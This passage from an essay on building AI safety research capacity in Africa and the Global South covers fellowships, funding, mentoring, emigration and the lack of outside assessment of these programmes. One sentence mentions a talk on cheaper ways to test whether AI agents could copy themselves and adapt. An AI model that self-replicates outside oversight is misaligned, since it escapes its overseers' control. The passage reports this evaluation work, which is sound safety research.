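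Several speakers gave examples that theorists could use. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described an AI service for pregnant women in Malawi. The local phrase for waters breaking translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water". A model that relies on such a translation could miss that the woman needs to go to a clinic, even though nobody has asked it anything dangerous and no safeguard has failed.

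Natasha Crampton of Microsoft then explained why it is hard to find all such cases by testing. Companies would need to cover thousands of languages and perhaps millions of cultural settings, and repeat the tests as their systems changed. For Africa alone, 2,000 languages and ten uses would mean 20,000 sets of tests for each new model. Testers would know where to look first if they had a theory that predicted where meaning gets lost, perhaps from how often a language uses everyday phrases for medical emergencies. The network's members are well placed to develop such a theory, but none of the five projects is mainly about explanation.

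Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, suggested that the network publish a Global South AI safety report with a broad definition of safety. Three months later, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced such a report, with a first edition due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. Thigo's suggestion may have prompted the report, or the organisers may already have had it in mind. The report is meant to identify where existing safety frameworks fall short, which would contribute to theory if the writers also explain why.

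### Outputs by type

| Organisation | Theory | Other technical work | Evaluation | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA | An argument that African conditions reveal universal failures | Few examples | An assessment of the case for African safety tests | Model access, regional capacity, AI manipulation |
| AI Safety South Africa | A project on similarity-based cooperation | Steering models, a tool for group discussion | Predicting performance on long tasks, a privacy benchmark | A talk on European AI law |
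| African Hub | A classification of gendered harms, in progress | Planned | Planned | Planned |
| Global South Network | Possibly the planned report | None announced | Three projects | Procurement guidelines, a submission to the United Nations |

Some of the evaluation work is close to theory. Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa, was lead author of a 2025 workshop paper on predicting how models will perform on long tasks. If a model's results on several ten-minute tasks reliably predicted whether it could finish a ten-hour one, researchers could estimate abilities they can't afford to test. Explaining why some short tasks predict better than others would contribute to safety theory.

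AI Safety South Africa also has people working on models' internals. Its *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025) lists a talk on steering a language model by editing a single thought, and another on cheaper ways to test whether AI agents could copy themselves and adapt. Fifteen people attended the event.

### Mentors, isolation and short grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the Cape Town fellowship, none of them at an African institution. They worked in the United States, Canada, Germany and Singapore, among other places. Seattle is ten hours behind Cape Town in January, so a fellow with a mentor in Seattle had to work late or wait a day for an answer. Research managers in Cape Town could help with planning and careers, but a theorist also needs someone who knows the problem well enough to say when a proof is wrong.

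There may also be few peers. When the fellowship had money for only six people, its organisers called the size of the group their most urgent risk. Six people can form 15 pairs, ten can form 45 and fifteen can form 105, so a few extra fellows greatly increase the chance that another fellow is interested in the same question. In March 2026 the organisers also held a workshop at Stellenbosch University with the university's Policy Innovation Lab, where the fellows could meet other South African researchers.

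Funding for the fellowship was uncertain until late. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raised another $35,000, and the organisers had secured $30,000 from a different fund. If that money counted towards the condition, they needed $5,000 more to receive the $100,000. They expected the foundation to drop the condition, but they were recruiting from over 1,000 applicants without knowing how many they could pay.

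In Brookings' online discussion *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Chege said that African researchers lack money for safety work and often lack reliable electricity and internet access. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies reported similar power and internet problems in the Caribbean. Such outages could help researchers develop a better theory of human oversight, but they also interrupt calls with mentors.

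Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student of Māori descent in Australia, complained of a different kind of isolation, saying that Indigenous people in the field are "viewed as an extraction source rather than colleagues". His experience suggests that being in a favourable location doesn't guarantee a say in the research.

Researchers can also struggle to describe their work in a way that satisfies both funders and people at home. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, writes that existential risk sounds abstract and Western to Nigerian officials, but that they respond at once to the fear that Nigerian workers and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. He thinks national interests and global safety belong together. But a researcher who needs a grant from California and a meeting with a minister in Abuja may have to write two different accounts of the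 same project.

### Work that outsiders miss

The Cape Town fellows presented their research as posters. AI Safety South Africa's other output includes talks and a workshop paper, and some of ILINA's best-known work consists of commentaries. Publication counts miss much of this, so a researcher who looked only at papers from the main conferences could wrongly conclude that little was happening in Cape Town or Nairobi.

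Maia Levy Daniel, who represented Latin America in the Brookings discussion, said that "AI safety" has no settled meaning in the region and no perfect translation into Spanish. Governments there discuss bias, transparency and human oversight, often under the heading of responsible AI. A search for "AI safety" will therefore miss people in Bogotá who study the same failures under another name, and they may not realise that an AI safety fund would consider them.

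Surveys of AI safety programmes have similar gaps. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* traced more than 600 current and former fellows from nine large programmes, which did not include ILINA or AI Safety South Africa. A Kenyan who attended ILINA's seminar and then joined GovAI, a British research institute, would appear in the data as a GovAI fellow, so the British institute would get credit for someone the Nairobi programme had found and trained.

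The new networks could make such work easier to find, provided there aren't too many of them. An organisation with three employees can't attend every network's meetings and still do research. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, pointed out at the New Delhi launch that other networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted the networks to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need several countries to work together.

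### Leaving, returning and working from a distance

Regional programmes can make emigration easier, since they give talented people a first publication and introductions abroad. ILINA reports that its alumni have gone on to fellowships such as GovAI's and to leading AI governance organisations. AI Safety South Africa says it helped at least ten people make major career changes, including one who joined BlueDot Impact, a London-based training organisation, and one who joined the MATS programme in Berkeley. Neither says how many of these people moved abroad or later came back.

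Programmes tend to list such posts as successes, and for the individuals and the field they usually are. But if ILINA sent all its graduates to Oxford, its record would look excellent to a donor, and Nairobi would still have nobody to supervise the next group.

If a programme spends $20,500 on each of ten people and seven leave, it pays about $68,000 for each researcher who stays. If two later return, the cost per researcher falls to $41,000, and the returnees bring contacts and experience they couldn't have acquired at home. Even if none return, the region may have gained three researchers it would not otherwise have had.

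People can also help from a distance. Tan Zhi Xuan, who moved to Singapore after co-writing *Beyond Preferences*, was one of the Cape Town mentors. Hyams's group got research money from the British safety institute without moving to Britain. These arrangements let people keep working where they live, although the foreign partner may still choose the research question.

Talent also moves to South Africa. The Cape Town organisers wanted to attract foreigners who faced strict visa rules in Britain or the United States or preferred a cheaper city, and the fellowship brought in people from China, India and Brazil. The organisers also reported growing demand for safety researchers at three South African universities. If they are right, some fellows could find permanent work nearby.

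Others move within Africa. Gathoni Ireri, lead author of the paper on Africa-centric evaluations, is a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. She studied psychology at a Kenyan university. Her career may not be typical, but it shows that a researcher can contribute to safety theory without first leaving for the main centres.

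### How far to trust the success stories

No outside assessment measures what these programmes achieved. Donors' comments on Manifund come closest, but they are mostly encouragement. One donor supported ILINA because he knew the work of its founder, Cecil Abungu, and trusted him. That may be a sensible way to choose a project, but it gives little evidence of the programme's effect.

A camp for South African students in late 2024 surveyed its participants before and after. According to its report on Manifund, the number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about contacts fell only from 11 to nine. A few days of teaching can evidently make people feel better informed, but giving them a professional network is harder. Six of the 24 participants were also setting up university groups, which is better evidence than a change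 in how people felt.

None of these programmes reports a comparison group. This matters most for the Cape Town fellowship, because people who beat 99 other applicants would probably do well without it. The organisers could compare the ten fellows with the ten applicants who came closest to getting a place. But if five fellows and three of the others published safety research within two years, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour about a third of the time. Several years of results would be more informative.

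### Designs that have led to theory

ILINA has the strongest claim to have produced theory, because the paper by Ireri and her colleagues makes an argument about misalignment. Abungu, a co-author, was a more senior researcher at ILINA. The question and some of the supervision therefore came from within the organisation, although its published topics had not included work of this kind.

In Cape Town, the foreign mentors brought the theory. A fellow with three months can't spend two of them looking for a good problem, so it helps if a mentor arrives with one. But the fellow may then learn to solve problems without learning to choose them. The fellowship allowed topics outside the foundation's priorities only if a funder wanted to support them.

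The theories of elasticity and failed refusals came from groups at universities in Beijing and Abu Dhabi, where researchers' access to colleagues and computers didn't end after three months. South Africa's universities could offer something similar if the demand for safety researchers leads to permanent posts.

A short programme could also give its best participants more time. A mentor could set the question for the first three months, and one fellow could then get two more years to work on her own question. At the Cape Town rate, her stipend for those two years would be about $75,000, slightly less than ILINA still had to raise.
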